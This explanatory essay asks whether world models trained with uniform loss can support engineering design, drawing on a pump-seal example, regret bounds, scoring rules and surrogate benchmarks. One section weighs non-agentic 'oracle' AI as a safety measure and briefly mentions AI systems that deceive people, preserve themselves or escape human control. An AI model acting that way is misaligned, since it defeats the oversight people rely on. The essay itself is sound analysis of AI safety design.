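# Can uniformly accurate world models support engineering design without goal-directed focus?

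## The question, its terms and the argument behind it

A world model is a learned model that predicts the state of a system, or how that state changes, given conditions and actions. Robots plan with such models, and engineers use them in place of slow simulations. Developers can train one to predict every part of the state equally accurately, or to predict accurately what matters for some purpose. The choice matters in practice because an engineering design can fail over a single detail that barely affects the average error. It also matters for AI safety, because some researchers propose to build powerful AI as an oracle, a system that predicts and answers questions but pursues no goals. Could an oracle do engineering design, or does design require a predictor with a goal?

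### A pump housing and its seal

In an invented example, an engineer is designing the housing of an industrial pump and can vary the wall thickness, the position of the cooling ribs and the alloy. A simulation describes each candidate housing with 1,000 numbers, together called the state, which give temperatures, stresses and flow speeds at points throughout the metal and the fluid. One of them is the temperature of a rubber seal around the shaft. The pump works unless the seal gets hotter than 120 °C, when it hardens and the pump leaks. Across the housings that the engineer would seriously consider, none of the other 999 numbers determines whether the pump works. This example is more extreme than most real cases.

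A world model of this pump takes a housing and its running conditions and returns the 1,000 numbers. This fits the core definition in *Agentic World Modeling*, a survey by Chu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in which a world model predicts the next state from a state and an action. Here the action is the choice of housing. *How Should World Models Be Evaluated for Embodied Decision-Making?* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) separates a narrow reading of the term from a broad one. On the narrow reading, a world model has to support reasoning about what an action would lead to and how good the result would be. The broad reading includes any model that predicts or generates future states. The broad reading is useful here because the dispute is over whether a model that leaves out how good the result would be can still serve design.

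Simulating one housing might take a day, so engineers often train a surrogate, a learned model that approximates a simulation or experiment and runs faster. They run the simulator on a sample of designs and fit the model to the results. *Interpretable and Explainable Surrogate Modeling for Simulations* (2026), a survey, warns that surrogates can be less accurate than the simulations they replace, particularly on inputs beyond the training data. A surrogate that returns all 1,000 numbers is a world model of the pump. But according to *Neural surrogates for designing gravitational wave detectors* (2025), when researchers use surrogates to work backwards from a desired result to a design, most of those surrogates predict only one or a few values that summarise the design's quality. Choosing those values means deciding in advance what matters, so the argument below is about surrogates that predict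 the whole state, which don't require that decision.

The seal temperature is the pump's quantity of interest, meaning the number, computed from the state, that determines whether a design is good. *A posteriori error estimation for coarse or distorted meshes* (2026) gives as examples the displacement at a point, the flux through a surface and an average stress. Numerical analysts use "goal-oriented" methods to concentrate a simulation's computation on such a number. *A pedagogical review on a posteriori error estimation in Finite Element computations* (2021) explains that the motive for these methods is that a simulation that reduces its overall error can use up its available computing time on complicated features that don't affect the output the engineer wants. The "goal" is a formula that a person writes down, and the term doesn't imply that the simulation has goals of its own.

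Once engineers have a fast predictor, they can use it for design search, a human or automatic process that proposes designs and keeps those predicted to perform best. *Gradient-based optimization of nuclear criticality experiments using neural surrogate eigenvalue sensitivities* (2026) describes an automatic one. A neural network takes a map of which material sits in each cell of a 32-by-32 grid and predicts how sensitive an experiment with that layout would be to the underlying nuclear data. The researchers use that prediction to score how well the experiment matches the reactor technology they care about. Because the network is differentiable, they can also compute how changing each cell would affect the score, and the search adjusts the layout step by step to raise it.

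Regret is how much worse the chosen design is than the best available one. If a search settles on a housing whose seal runs at 131 °C when the best candidate would have kept it at 104 °C, the regret is 27 °C.

Training, for its part, needs a number to reduce, and the usual choice is the mean squared error. For one housing it is

$$\mathrm{MSE} = \frac{1}{1000}\sum_{j=1}^{1000}(\hat{s}_j - s_j)^2,$$

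where $s_j$ is the true value of variable $j$ and $\hat{s}_j$ the predicted one. Training then averages this over all the sample housings. Suppose the engineer has rescaled every variable so that its variance across the sample is 1. A predictor with a squared error of 0.01 on each variable scores 0.0100. Now let a second predictor carry no information about the seal at all, so that it returns the average seal temperature for every housing. Its squared error on the seal is 1, a hundred times larger, yet if it matches the first predictor elsewhere its score only rises to 0.0110. If it is also a tenth better on the other 999 variables, it scores 0.00999 and wins.

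### Two meanings of "uniform"

People call a world model uniform in two senses, and much of the dispute comes from confusing them. *Uniformly weighted training* means that every state variable or data point counts equally in the loss, the number that training reduces. *Uniform accuracy* means that the model's error is small everywhere, including in the worst case, which uniformly weighted training does not guarantee.

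In *Learning ReLU networks to high uniform accuracy is intractable*, Berner, Grohs and Voigtlaender (2022) trained a network to learn a wavy function of one variable, using 1,000 samples drawn evenly from that variable's range. The average error was 0.0028, but the worst error was 0.19, nearly seventy times as large. This is the worst error across inputs, which in the pump example are housings. Uniform accuracy rules out such large errors on particular housings. It also rules out failures across variables, where a predictor is right about 999 variables on every housing but always wrong about the seal.

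A uniformly accurate world model would support the pump's design almost by definition, because if every variable is within half a degree, or a similar margin in its own unit, for every housing, then the seal is too. But a uniformly trained model can miss the seal, as the arithmetic above shows. People who make these two claims disagree only about whether realistic amounts of data and computation bring equal-weight training close enough to accuracy everywhere. Yu and colleagues argue that a globally accurate model is enough for planning, but that planning does not need one and finite capacity makes one unattainable. They draw this from work on objective mismatch, the gap between what a model is trained for (prediction) and what it is used for (choosing actions).

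Equal weighting also depends on the choice of units and measuring points. If the engineer records pressures in pascals and temperatures in degrees, the squared pressure errors will dominate the loss. Rescaling solves that problem, but if 400 of the 1,000 measuring points sit in one thick flange, the flange still gets 40% of the weight. A commenter under the forum post *More accurate models can be worse* made the general point that accuracy requires a distribution of questions, because it is the share of some set of questions that a model gets right, and somebody has to choose the set. The post's author replied that in practice a test set of samples already determines this distribution. That is true, but the people who assembled the test set chose the samples.

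### Where focus can enter

Goal-directed focus means devoting more accuracy, data or computation to what matters for a purpose. In the pump case, it can enter in four places.

The most direct option is to change the loss. The engineer could multiply the seal's squared error by 500, or replace prediction error with the regret of the housings that the predictions lead to. The second method is called decision-focused learning.

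Focus can also enter through the data. Even if the loss treats all points alike, the engineer can run most of the simulations on housings whose seals come out near 120 °C, and the predictor will be better there because it was trained on more of them. A person or a program may choose those simulations. Another commenter on *More accurate models can be worse* suggested using reinforcement learning (training by reward) to choose what to try to predict, and prediction error alone to update the model afterwards.

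A purpose can also come from the questions people ask the predictor, as when an engineer asks only whether a housing keeps its seal below 120 °C. Such a question doesn't change the predictor's training, but it may still direct computation if the predictor can work longer on what it is asked.

The last place a purpose can enter is the design search. This may be a separate program that compares a predicted seal temperature with the limit and keeps or discards the housing, which can leave the predictor unchanged. A purpose therefore shapes what the predictor learns when it enters through the loss or the data, but in the questions and the search it need only shape how someone uses a finished predictor.

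### The argument in five premises

A non-agentic oracle is an AI that answers questions about the world and has no preferences about what happens in it. One current design is the Scientist AI, which Bengio, Cohen and colleagues describe in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* describes its core as a system that takes a statement and returns the probability that the statement is true. Safety researchers want such an oracle because an AI with no stake in outcomes would have no motive to deceive people, preserve itself or escape their control. The argument against relying on one for engineering is as follows.

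1. A predictor of limited capacity, trained under a uniform loss, spends that capacity where the total error is largest.
2. The success of a design often depends on variables that add little to that total.
3. So the predictor misses those variables.
4. The cure is focus, and a goal has to supply it.
5. A system that a goal has focused is goal-directed.

Therefore a non-agentic oracle cannot do engineering design.

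If this is true, the oracle cannot do much of the scientific and technical work that would make it a real alternative to agents, and developers who want that work done will build agents instead.

The closest older version of this argument is the essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, which argues that data points differ in how much a learner can gain from them and in how much computation they warrant. The essay infers that an algorithm that chooses its own data, computation and experiments will learn better than one that cannot, and it counts such choosing as agency. It draws a broader conclusion than the one above, that AIs confined to answering would be worse at prediction as well as at acting, and that competitors with agents would displace them. The five premises require only the narrower claim about design.

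Premise 1 depends on capacity being scarce. "Capacity" covers everything that can run short: the size of the network, its training time and the computation it has for each answer. Statisticians call a model misspecified when it belongs to a class that cannot represent the true relation however much data it gets, as a network too small for the pump would be. Bengio and colleagues, who support the oracle, accept that capacity is scarce. They expect their system's inference network to be constantly short of computation, so that any extra task makes it less precise somewhere else. They argue that a hidden scheme would therefore make the predictor less accurate, and that training would tend to remove it. On the argument above, the same shortage leaves no capacity for modelling the seal.

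Wang, Fan and Huang (2026) give a small, clean demonstration of premise 2 in *Not All Errors Matter*. They built a grid world in which an agent has to fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal. Twelve numbers describe the state. Six matter to the task, and the other six are distractions, such as a colour that never changes and an object that wanders at random. The researchers took the true rules of this world, added noise to chosen variables and gave each resulting model to the same planner. Two models had nearly equal total errors, 0.151 and 0.152, but the planner succeeded 97% of the time with the one whose noise was all on the distractions and 37% of the time with the one that had substantial noise on the variables that matter. The comparison shows how much success can depend on a few variables. Because the researchers placed the errors by hand, it does not show whether ordinary training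 would put errors in those variables, which is the subject of premise 3. Their finding on that premise is narrower. Networks that they trained from data had systematic errors on rare events that decided the outcome but added little to the total error.

Premise 4 has defenders in reinforcement learning research. *Policy-Aware Model Learning for Policy Gradient Methods* (2020) argues that conventional training cannot identify which features of the environment a decision depends on, and so can use a model's limited capacity on details the decision does not need. It proposes including parts of the decision problem in the model's training. For premise 4 to hold, this approach must help and the alternatives must fail, including using a larger network, collecting more data of every kind, and having an engineer simply ask about the seal.

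The best support for premise 5 comes from people who want the oracle built. In *The Scientist AI*, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues call a system goal-directed when it prefers one outcome in its environment to another, all else being equal. They write that a classifier trained to match the observed frequencies of its classes has no such preference, but one that artificially puts double weight on one class "does have a preference". A pump predictor with 500 times the weight on its seal seems similar to the second classifier. The similarity may not be close, since the extra weight rewards accuracy about the seal and favours neither a hot seal nor a cool one. The argument also needs "goal" to mean the same thing in premises 4 and 5, but it can be the engineer's goal in premise 4, a pump that does not leak, and has to be the system's own in premise 5.

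## What a low prediction error guarantees about a design

If a predictor is accurate enough about every candidate design, choosing the design it rates best is safe. Give each design $d$ a true merit $m(d)$, such as how many degrees its seal stays below the limit, and a predicted merit $\hat m(d)$. Suppose the two differ by at most $e$ for every design. Then an engineer who builds the design with the highest predicted merit has a regret of at most $2e$. To see why, let $d^\ast$ be the truly best design and $\hat d$ the one with the highest predicted merit:

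$$\begin{aligned} m(d^\ast) &\le \hat m(d^\ast) + e \\ &\le \hat m(\hat d) + e \\ &\le m(\hat d) + 2e \end{aligned}$$

The first line holds because the predictor underrates the best design by at most $e$. The second holds because no design has a higher predicted merit than $\hat d$, and the third because the predictor overrates $\hat d$ by at most $e$.

If a predictor is within 0.5 °C on every pump housing, choosing the housing with the lowest prediction gives a seal at most 1 °C hotter than the coolest one available. This difference, the regret, can reach the full 1 °C. Suppose two seals run at 104 °C and 105 °C, and the predictor is half a degree too high on the first and half a degree too low on the second. It then predicts 104.5 °C for both, and the engineer may build the worse one. *Decision-Focused Learning* (Liu, 2026) gives a related bound for problems whose cost is linear in the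 decision, where the regret is at most the error in the predicted costs multiplied by the diameter of the set of allowed decisions.

The proof uses the predictor's error on only two designs, the best one and the chosen one. Errors on other designs don't matter unless they change the choice. For example, predicting 200 °C for a seal that would actually reach 150 °C does no harm, since the engineer would reject that housing either way. Design therefore needs less than uniform accuracy, but nobody knows in advance which two designs will matter. The choice itself depends on the predictor's errors, because a search is more likely to pick a design that the predictor overrates. Uniform accuracy keeps the error small on both designs, whichever they turn out to be.

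The bound also concerns merit, but a world model predicts the state, and the formula that computes merit from the state can magnify errors. Suppose an engineer computes the leak past the seal by subtracting one flow of about 1,000 litres an hour from another. If the model is within 1 litre an hour on each flow, the computed leak can be off by 2 litres an hour, which makes it useless when the true leak is 1 litre an hour. The problem is worse when merit is pass-or-fail, because half a degree of error near 120 °C can turn a failure into a pass. The engineer can handle this by leaving a margin. If errors are at most 0.5 °C, every housing predicted at 119.5 °C or below works, though this also rejects a few good ones.

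### Three gaps between a low average error and a good design

Uniform accuracy would therefore be enough, given a sensible margin. But training usually gives developers a low average error, which can accompany a bad design for three reasons, concerning capacity, the worst case and spread.

The first issue is capacity. As in the earlier arithmetic, suppose a predictor returns the average seal temperature for every housing, but now predicts the other 999 variables exactly. Each variable is rescaled to a variance of 1. The predictor's R-squared, a common measure of the share of total variance that predictions account for, is 0.999. Most engineers would be happy with that figure, but the predictor cannot tell a pump that works from one that leaks.

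Limited capacity can produce this predictor. Suppose the other 999 variables form 27 groups of 37, and within each group they rise and fall together, as temperatures do in neighbouring patches of metal, while the seal varies independently of them all. Suppose also that the model is linear and must represent each housing with 27 internal numbers. If it uses one number per group, it loses only the seal, which is one unit of variance out of 1,000. If it uses one of the numbers for the seal, it loses a whole group, which is 37 units. Training with equal weights will therefore drop the seal. The engineer could keep the seal in the model by weighting its squared error more than 37 times as heavily as the others, or by adding a 28th number.

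The example is harsh because it treats the seal's temperature as independent of the other variables. In a real pump, it would partly follow the temperature of the surrounding metal. If its correlation with one of the groups were 0.9, the model would capture about 81% of the seal's variance without a separate number for it. The capacity gap is widest for variables that are very important to the design and uncorrelated with the others.

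The worst-case gap can appear even when the predictor models only merit. Suppose merit runs from 0 to 5 and a search compares 10,000 designs. A mean absolute error as small as 0.001 still allows a total error of 10, all of which can fall on one design. If the predictor gives a worthless design a score of 10 and rates every other design perfectly, the search picks the worthless one. The $2e$ bound still holds, but $e$ is now 10, so it only limits the regret to 20 on a scale that stops at 5. Squaring the errors gives the bad design more weight, but the root-mean-square error is still only 0.1, which would also pass for a good result on this scale. For a given average error, the largest possible error on a single design grows with the number of designs compared.

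The spread gap concerns outcomes that vary between copies of a design because castings and loads differ. Suppose the predicted peak stress in a pump's housing wall is 240 MPa and the wall cracks above 250 MPa. If the stress follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 10 MPa, about 16% of the pumps will crack. If the standard deviation is 3 MPa, about 0.04% will. In both cases, a prediction of 240 MPa minimizes expected squared error, so an engineer could not tell the two designs apart using even a perfect predictor trained on squared error.

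Whether this matters depends on the decision. Liu shows that the mean is enough when the objective is linear in the uncertain quantities and the constraints are fixed. It is no longer enough when the objective is nonlinear or the constraints are uncertain, such as the stress limit for a casting of variable quality. The standard example is a shop that orders stock before it knows the demand. If ordering a unit costs 2 and missing a sale costs 10, the best order is the 80th percentile of demand, so the shop should predict that number instead of the average. With several products, a single number for each uncertain quantity may not be enough. Liu cites counterexamples in which no point estimate of these quantities leads to the best decision.

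### The hungry tourist and the death chamber

The forum post *More accurate models can be worse* argues for the capacity gap with two stories. In the first, a hungry tourist has a map that shows places to eat and sights to visit. A supervillain steals it and leaves a long book that lists the home of every resident. The book contains far more information about the city than the map did, but it doesn't help the tourist find lunch. The post suggests that a machine learning model resembling the book could still achieve a lower loss than one resembling the map.

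The second story is meant to show that a more accurate model need not be better on average over the goals somebody might have. Unhelpful Man locks the tourist in a room whose door has a password, and a wrong guess sets off a machine that kills whoever is inside. He offers a library about the room in exchange for the book about the city. The tourist accepts and finds many volumes on saws, poison gas and electrocution, but not the password, which was on page 152 of the city book. Almost any goal requires getting out of the room alive, so the trade was bad for nearly all goals, even though it increased the total amount of information.

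Both stories assume limited capacity, so the tourist, for example, must give up the map to take the book. They show that a lower loss can come with worse decisions, but not how often it does. The post's author allows that models trained for accuracy may be good enough in practice. A commenter offered a real case from databases, where the software that plans how to run a query uses statistics about the data to estimate how much work each possible plan would take. The usual remedy for bad plans is to add more detailed statistics, but occasionally this makes the software choose a worse plan.

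The commenter who tied accuracy to a choice of questions would say that the book is no more accurate than the map and only answers different questions. That commenter proposed scoring a model on the questions the decision-maker will ask, weighted by how much a right answer to each is worth, but conceded that nobody can optimise for that directly because the questions aren't known beforehand. If the only question is "which action is best?", the model itself has to determine which smaller questions to answer on the way.

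The objection is right about the word "accurate", but it doesn't solve the engineer's problem. Weighting 1,000 variables equally in training is already a choice about how much each one matters, and it gives the seal one thousandth of the weight.

### What enough data and capacity would change

Defenders of uniform training can reply that the swap is artificial. With enough data and capacity, a predictor has no reason to give up the seal, because the best prediction of each variable doesn't depend on the predictions of the others. For a given housing, let $\mu_j$ be the mean of variable $j$ and $\sigma_j^2$ its variance around that mean. If the engineer puts a weight $w_j$ on each variable, the expected loss is

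$$\mathbb{E}\sum_j w_j(\hat s_j - s_j)^2 = \sum_j w_j\left[\sigma_j^2 + (\hat s_j - \mu_j)^2\right].$$

No prediction can reduce the $\sigma_j^2$ terms. The rest is a sum of squares, which reaches zero when every $\hat s_j$ equals the conditional mean $\mu_j$. This holds for any positive weights, so multiplying the seal's error by 500 would not change the ideal predictor. A model with enough capacity can represent all of these means at once, without trading accuracy on one variable for accuracy on another.

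Ge, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift*, prove a similar result about the choice of data points. They consider a model trained on one distribution of inputs and used on another, as when an engineer simulates housings of all kinds but cares mostly about the cool-running ones. They show that if the model class contains the true relation, plain maximum likelihood, which gives the cool-running housings no extra weight, is the best possible method up to a constant factor. Maximum likelihood chooses the parameters that make the observed data most probable, and it is equivalent to least squares when the errors are normal with equal variance. If the class does not contain the true relation, they find that weighting can work better.

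Their theorem covers models with a fixed number of parameters and requires a minimum amount of data. The error it allows also grows if the training inputs reveal little about the parameters that matter in use, so it gives no useful guarantee about cool-running housings to an engineer who never simulated one. Within those limits, the reply closes the capacity gap and undermines the step from premise 1 to premise 3, because a predictor with enough capacity for everything misses nothing that the data reveal.

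Real predictors may fall short of that ideal. Ge and colleagues argue that today's large models are expressive enough to come close to containing the truth, while Liu notes that training on decision quality can still do better when the model class is misspecified. An overall R-squared of 0.999 doesn't show how close a predictor comes, because a predictor could get that score by losing the seal or by being slightly imprecise about everything. Reporting R-squared separately for each of the 1,000 variables would expose the loss, because the seal's would be zero. Producing this list doesn't require knowing what the pump is for, but someone has to know that the seal's row is the one to worry about.

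### Why the worst case remains

More capacity does much less to reduce the worst-case gap. The argument from conditional means applies to an average over designs, and a large error on one design in a million barely changes that average. Only data near that design can correct the error.

Berner and colleagues, whose network had a worst error nearly seventy times its average, also calculated how many samples it would take to guarantee uniform accuracy. They assumed that the unknown function is itself a neural network of a known size, built from rectified linear units, the simplest common type of artificial neuron. Even so, the number of samples needed grows exponentially with the number of inputs. With 15 inputs, seven layers and moderate limits on the network's coefficients, guaranteeing an error below about 0.001 everywhere takes more samples than there are atoms in the universe. The number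 needed for a small average error grows only polynomially with the number of inputs.

The proof uses a function that is zero everywhere except for one narrow spike, which networks of this kind can represent. However the learner places its samples, some such spike fits between them, so the learner gets the same data as it would if the function were zero throughout. Choosing each sample based on the earlier ones doesn't provide the guarantee either. Berner and colleagues also saw the effect in experiments. In one, a network trained on 100 samples of another network's output had a worst error about eleven times its average error, because the target had spikes that no sample landed on.

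Grohs, Lanthaler and Trautner (2025), in *Theory-to-Practice Gap for Neural Networks and Neural Operators*, extend this kind of result to neural operators, which engineers use as surrogates for physical simulations. A neural operator takes a whole function as input, such as the load at every point of a surface, and returns another, such as the resulting stress field. For root-mean-square error, the most one could hope to guarantee is that a hundred times more data cuts the error tenfold. The worst-case error cannot be guaranteed to fall in proportion to any fixed power of the number of samples, however small the power. Grohs and colleagues stress that the barrier is the information in the samples, not the size of the model.

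These results concern the least favourable function in a very large class, and a pump's merit function is probably not the least favourable. Berner and colleagues leave open whether typical functions behave this badly, and they point out that knowledge about the target function can remove the problem. If merit is a polynomial of degree below $m$ in a single variable, for example, $m$ samples determine it exactly. The number of inputs also matters. An engineer who tries every combination of ten values for each of three design variables needs 1,000 simulations, which is feasible if merit varies smoothly between the grid points. With 15 design variables, the same grid needs $10^{15}$ simulations. It is therefore reasonable to hope for uniform accuracy on a small, smooth design problem, but not on a large one about which little is known beforehand.

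Design needs less than uniform accuracy, but good average accuracy is sometimes not enough to find a good design, as Balkanski, Rubinstein and Singer prove in *The Limitations of Optimization from Samples* (2015). They study coverage functions, which describe problems like placing a fixed number of leak sensors in a plant, where each position covers certain pipes and the merit of a set of positions is the total value of the pipes covered. From a manageable number of random examples, a learner can predict such a function to within any chosen percentage on almost every set drawn from the same source. If the learner can instead ask for the merit of any set it chooses, a known method finds a set worth at least 63% of the best. But with random examples alone, no algorithm can guarantee any fixed fraction of the best merit, however small.

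In their construction, some positions are good, some are bad, and the rest are "masking" positions that together cover everything. Good positions are better than bad ones only when a set contains many of them. Small random sets contain too few good positions for the difference to show, and large random sets contain so many masking positions that the good and bad ones add nothing. The best set is small and made up entirely of good positions. A random sample of sets practically never includes one like it, so a learner cannot tell from the examples which positions are good.

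The theorem bears on premise 4 because it covers every algorithm limited to those examples, including one trained directly on regret. Changing the loss cannot make up for information missing from the data, but choosing which sets to evaluate can, so in this problem any useful focus has to enter through the data. The functions are contrived, however. For some simpler kinds, such as those where each position adds a fixed amount to the merit regardless of the others, Balkanski and colleagues get close to the best set from random examples alone. They also describe functions that can be optimised from samples but not reconstructed from them, which confirms that a good choice does not always need an accurate model.

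### Predicting the whole distribution

The spread gap, by contrast, can in principle be fixed for any design by training the predictor to output probabilities for the possible outcomes instead of a single best guess.

If the engineer knows the limit in advance, ordinary squared error can do this. The engineer adds a variable to the state that is 1 when the stress exceeds 250 MPa and 0 otherwise. The mean of that variable is the probability of cracking, so a predictor that minimises squared error will return 16% for one design and 0.04% for the other. But this works only for the limit chosen before training. If a customer later asks for a weaker alloy with a limit of 245 MPa, the probabilities become 31% and 5%, and the extra variable can't be used to find them. A predictor that has learned the whole distribution of the stress can give the probability of cracking for any limit.

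Training such a predictor takes a scoring rule, a formula that compares a forecast distribution $P$ with the outcome $y$ that occurs and returns a penalty $S(P, y)$. The rule is proper if a forecaster who believes the true distribution is $Q$ can never lower the expected penalty by reporting something else, and strictly proper if every other report raises it. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, trace the idea to the meteorologist Glenn Brier, who in 1950 wanted a rule that a dishonest forecaster could not exploit. Brier's rule for a yes-or-no event is $(p - y)^2$, where $p$ is the stated probability and $y$ is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. If the true probability is $q$, the expected penalty is

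$$q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2 = (p-q)^2 + q(1-q),$$

which is lowest at $p = q$. For a design that cracks 16% of the time, honesty costs 0.134 on average, and claiming that it never cracks costs 0.160.

A forecast of a quantity such as stress is commonly scored with the logarithmic score, $-\log p(y)$, where $p(y)$ is the probability density the forecast assigned to the value that occurred. For the design whose stress has a mean of 240 MPa and a standard deviation of 10 MPa, a forecast with the correct mean and standard deviation gets an average penalty of 3.72, while one with the correct mean but a standard deviation of 3 MPa gets 7.57. Squared error applied to the mean would score the two forecasts equally. In Waghmare and Ziegel's terms, squared error is proper but not strictly proper, because the true distribution scores no better than any other with the same mean.

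The continuous ranked probability score is the most direct illustration of why the predictor can be trained before anyone chooses a stress limit. It equals the Brier score for the event "the outcome is at most $x$", added up over every possible $x$. Training on it therefore gives every possible stress limit equal weight, just as uniform weighting does for variables.

Waghmare and Ziegel also show that the expected value of a strictly proper score is lowest only when the forecast matches the true distribution of outcomes for essentially every input. With enough data and capacity, a predictor trained on such a score therefore learns how likely each design is to fail, without being given a goal or told what counts as failure. It captures the spread of outcomes that a conditional mean leaves out. The engineer does have to supply the variation by running the simulator with different loads and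 castings, because if every run of a given housing uses the same conditions, the data contain no spread to learn.

However, distributions are harder to learn than means. A design can also depend on how variables vary together. If the seal overheats in 10% of pumps and the wall cracks in 10%, anywhere from 10% to 20% of pumps will fail, depending on how often both faults occur in the same pump. The predictor would have to learn the joint distribution, and scoring rules differ in how sensitive they are to errors in it. According to Waghmare and Ziegel, a family of rules called energy scores is rather insensitive to correlations, and researchers have proposed the variogram score to address this.

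The choice of scoring rule is also not neutral when a model's capacity is limited. Every proper rule ranks the true distribution first, but different rules can rank two imperfect forecasts in opposite orders, even with unlimited data. Waghmare and Ziegel conclude that people must choose the rule to suit the application, and they describe weighted versions that emphasise high-impact outcomes. Choosing a weighted rule means deciding which outcomes matter more, much like putting extra weight on the seal.

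A distributional predictor can report a very wide spread for an unfamiliar housing, and a cautious search would then pass that housing over. This does not reliably close the worst-case gap, because training still averages the score over the sampled housings. That average does not force the predictor to report a wide spread at a spike that lies between them.

Rare failures are the hardest case. Suppose a housing bursts once in 100,000 pumps and a predictor gives this a probability of zero. On average, the error adds only one ten-billionth to the predictor's Brier score. *Why scoring functions cannot assess tail properties* (2019) proves that no proper scoring rule can reliably distinguish distributions by their tails, meaning how quickly the probability falls off towards extreme values. *Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts* (2024) strengthens the result by showing that a forecast can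 have the wrong tail behaviour and still have an expected score as close as one likes to that of the true distribution. Even with a suitable score, evaluating forecasts of rare events can take large samples, as *Distributional Regression with Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) cautions. An engineer who simulates typical pumps would need about 100,000 runs to see the first burst, and would do better to simulate the thinnest castings under the heaviest loads.

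## What engineering surrogates get wrong when their average error is low

The pump's neglected seal is invented, but real surrogates can fail in similar ways. Tests on airflow, stress and crystals support premise 2, that a design's success often depends on quantities that add little to the total error. They give less support to premises 1 and 3, that a predictor misses these quantities because a uniform loss directs its limited capacity elsewhere. The loss did cause the errors in one stress-analysis experiment, but in the largest aerodynamic tests the main cause was a lack of data.

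### Air around an aircraft

*AeroZoo* (Sharpe, Gonzales and colleagues, 2026) released 3,815 simulated flow problems for training and testing surrogates. The shapes include cars, aircraft and machine parts, placed in eight kinds of enclosure, such as an open box, a duct or a box with two inlets. A network receives the shape, the enclosure, the incoming flow and the fluid's properties, and predicts the average velocity and pressure throughout the fluid. The benchmark uses the 2,816 problems whose averages had settled, 515 of which form its main test set.

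The simulator divides the fluid into cells, typically about five million per problem. The main velocity score is

$$\varepsilon_U = \frac{1}{U}\sqrt{\frac{\sum_i V_i\,\lVert \hat u_i - u_i\rVert^2}{\sum_i V_i}},$$

where $V_i$ is the volume of cell $i$, $u_i$ and $\hat u_i$ are the true and predicted velocities there, and $U$ is the speed at the inlet. A score of 0.08 therefore means a typical error of 8% of the inlet speed. Cells count in proportion to their volume, so the undisturbed fluid far from the body can dominate the score. A near-field version covers only the fluid within about one body length of the surface. There is also a force score, which adds up pressure and friction over the body's surface, takes the part that acts along the incoming flow (the drag, in a simple case) and gives its relative error.

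For comparison, Sharpe and colleagues score a trivial prediction in which the fluid moves at the inlet velocity everywhere, as if the body were not there. In open boxes, its velocity error is only 4.9% of the inlet speed, compared with 3.0% for the best network they tested, which Sharpe (2026) describes in *ISLA*. But the trivial prediction puts no pressure or friction on any surface, so it gives every body zero drag. Across the whole test set, it comes within 2% of the correct force for 0.2% of the bodies. The trivial prediction is similar to the pump predictor that always returned the average seal temperature.

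The volume-weighted score can also penalise a network that is better where it matters. For one aircraft, a network called GeoTransolver had a near-field error of 0.10, against 0.15 for the trivial prediction, but it scored worse over the whole domain, at 0.056 against 0.047. The outer region holds 93% of the volume, so the fluid near the aircraft gets only 7% of the weight. The four scores imply that the network's typical error in the outer region was about 0.05, roughly twice that of the trivial prediction, which outweighed its advantage near the aircraft.

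This case is evidence for premise 2 but not for premise 3, because the network did well near the aircraft and poorly in the empty air. This is probably because its training loss counted mesh points equally, whatever their volume, and the mesh is much finer near the body. Although the loss looks uniform, it gave more weight to the regions where the mesh's designers had decided detail was needed.

Drag depends on small details of the flow, as the simulator's own errors show. Sharpe and colleagues re-solved nine problems with different meshes. Making the mesh 1.5 times finer in each direction changed the velocities by an average of 1.4% of the inlet speed, but it changed the drag by a median of 3.7%. Using much thinner cells at the walls changed the velocities by 1.2% and the drag by a median of 6.9%. For one streamlined body, the drag changed by 36% because more of the smooth layer of flow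 along its surface became turbulent.

ISLA's average velocity error over the whole test set is 8.2%, about six times the change from refining the mesh. Near the body it is 11.2%, more than four times the corresponding change. Sharpe and colleagues scored the trained networks on velocity and pressure but not on force, so how well ISLA predicts drag on these problems is unknown. Five of the 515 test problems account for nearly half of ISLA's average pressure error, a practical example of the worst-case gap.

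### Stress around a hole

Holes and cavities concentrate stress, so parts often fail there. Cao and Song (2026), in *The norm, not the labels*, tested how the choice of loss affects stress predictions. They trained a transformer on 1,024 simulated blocks, each with up to three spherical cavities, clamped at one end and loaded in four ways. The transformer predicts how far each mesh point moves, and the stress follows from differences in movement between neighbouring points.

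Developers usually train such networks on the displacement error, which gives every mesh point equal weight. Cao and Song compared this with a loss based on the strain energy of the error, which is the elastic energy the block would store if deformed by the error alone. Both versions used the same network, examples, starting weights and training order. The strain-energy loss reduced the median error in von Mises stress, a single number that engineers compare with a material's limit, by a factor of 6.1. In a two-dimensional version with perforated plates, it more than halved the error.

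A prediction with a smaller displacement error can have a larger stress error. Suppose one prediction for an elastic bar one metre long has a displacement error that grows steadily from zero to 1 mm at the far end. Its strain, or relative stretch, is wrong by 0.001. A second prediction has a displacement error that ripples along the bar with an amplitude of only 0.01 mm, repeating every 10 mm. Its largest displacement error is a hundred times smaller, but its strain is wrong by up to $2\pi \times 0.01/10$, or about 0.006. Stress in an elastic bar is proportional to strain, so the second prediction's largest stress error is about six times that of the first.

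Cao and Song make this precise by splitting the error into patterns of deformation. If $\hat e_m$ is the amount of pattern $m$ in the error and $\lambda_m$ is the stiffness of that pattern, the two losses are based on

$$\sum_m \hat e_m^2 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \sum_m \lambda_m\,\hat e_m^2 .$$

The first sum is the squared displacement error and the second is the squared energy error. In the three-dimensional blocks checked, the stiffest pattern was between 29,000 and 520,000 times as stiff as the softest. Training on displacement error gives stiff and soft patterns the same weight, although the stiff ones contribute far more to the stress.

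This supports premise 3, since equal weighting did produce a network that was poor at what engineers need. But the better loss is also uniform in a sense, because the strain energy of the error is a weighted average of the squared stress error over the whole block, with no extra weight near the cavities. Cao and Song made a large improvement just by measuring the error in a more relevant quantity, without giving the network any information about which cavity might crack or how much stress the material could bear.

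Scarce capacity doesn't explain the result well either. Cao and Song also trained the network on energy alone, without any solved examples. In every run, this version did better than the displacement-trained network on all five of their measures, including peak stress and displacement itself. If the displacement-trained network had simply used its capacity on displacement, it should have done better on that measure. This comparison is less controlled than the first, because the two versions also differed in learning rate and in how they weighted the load cases.

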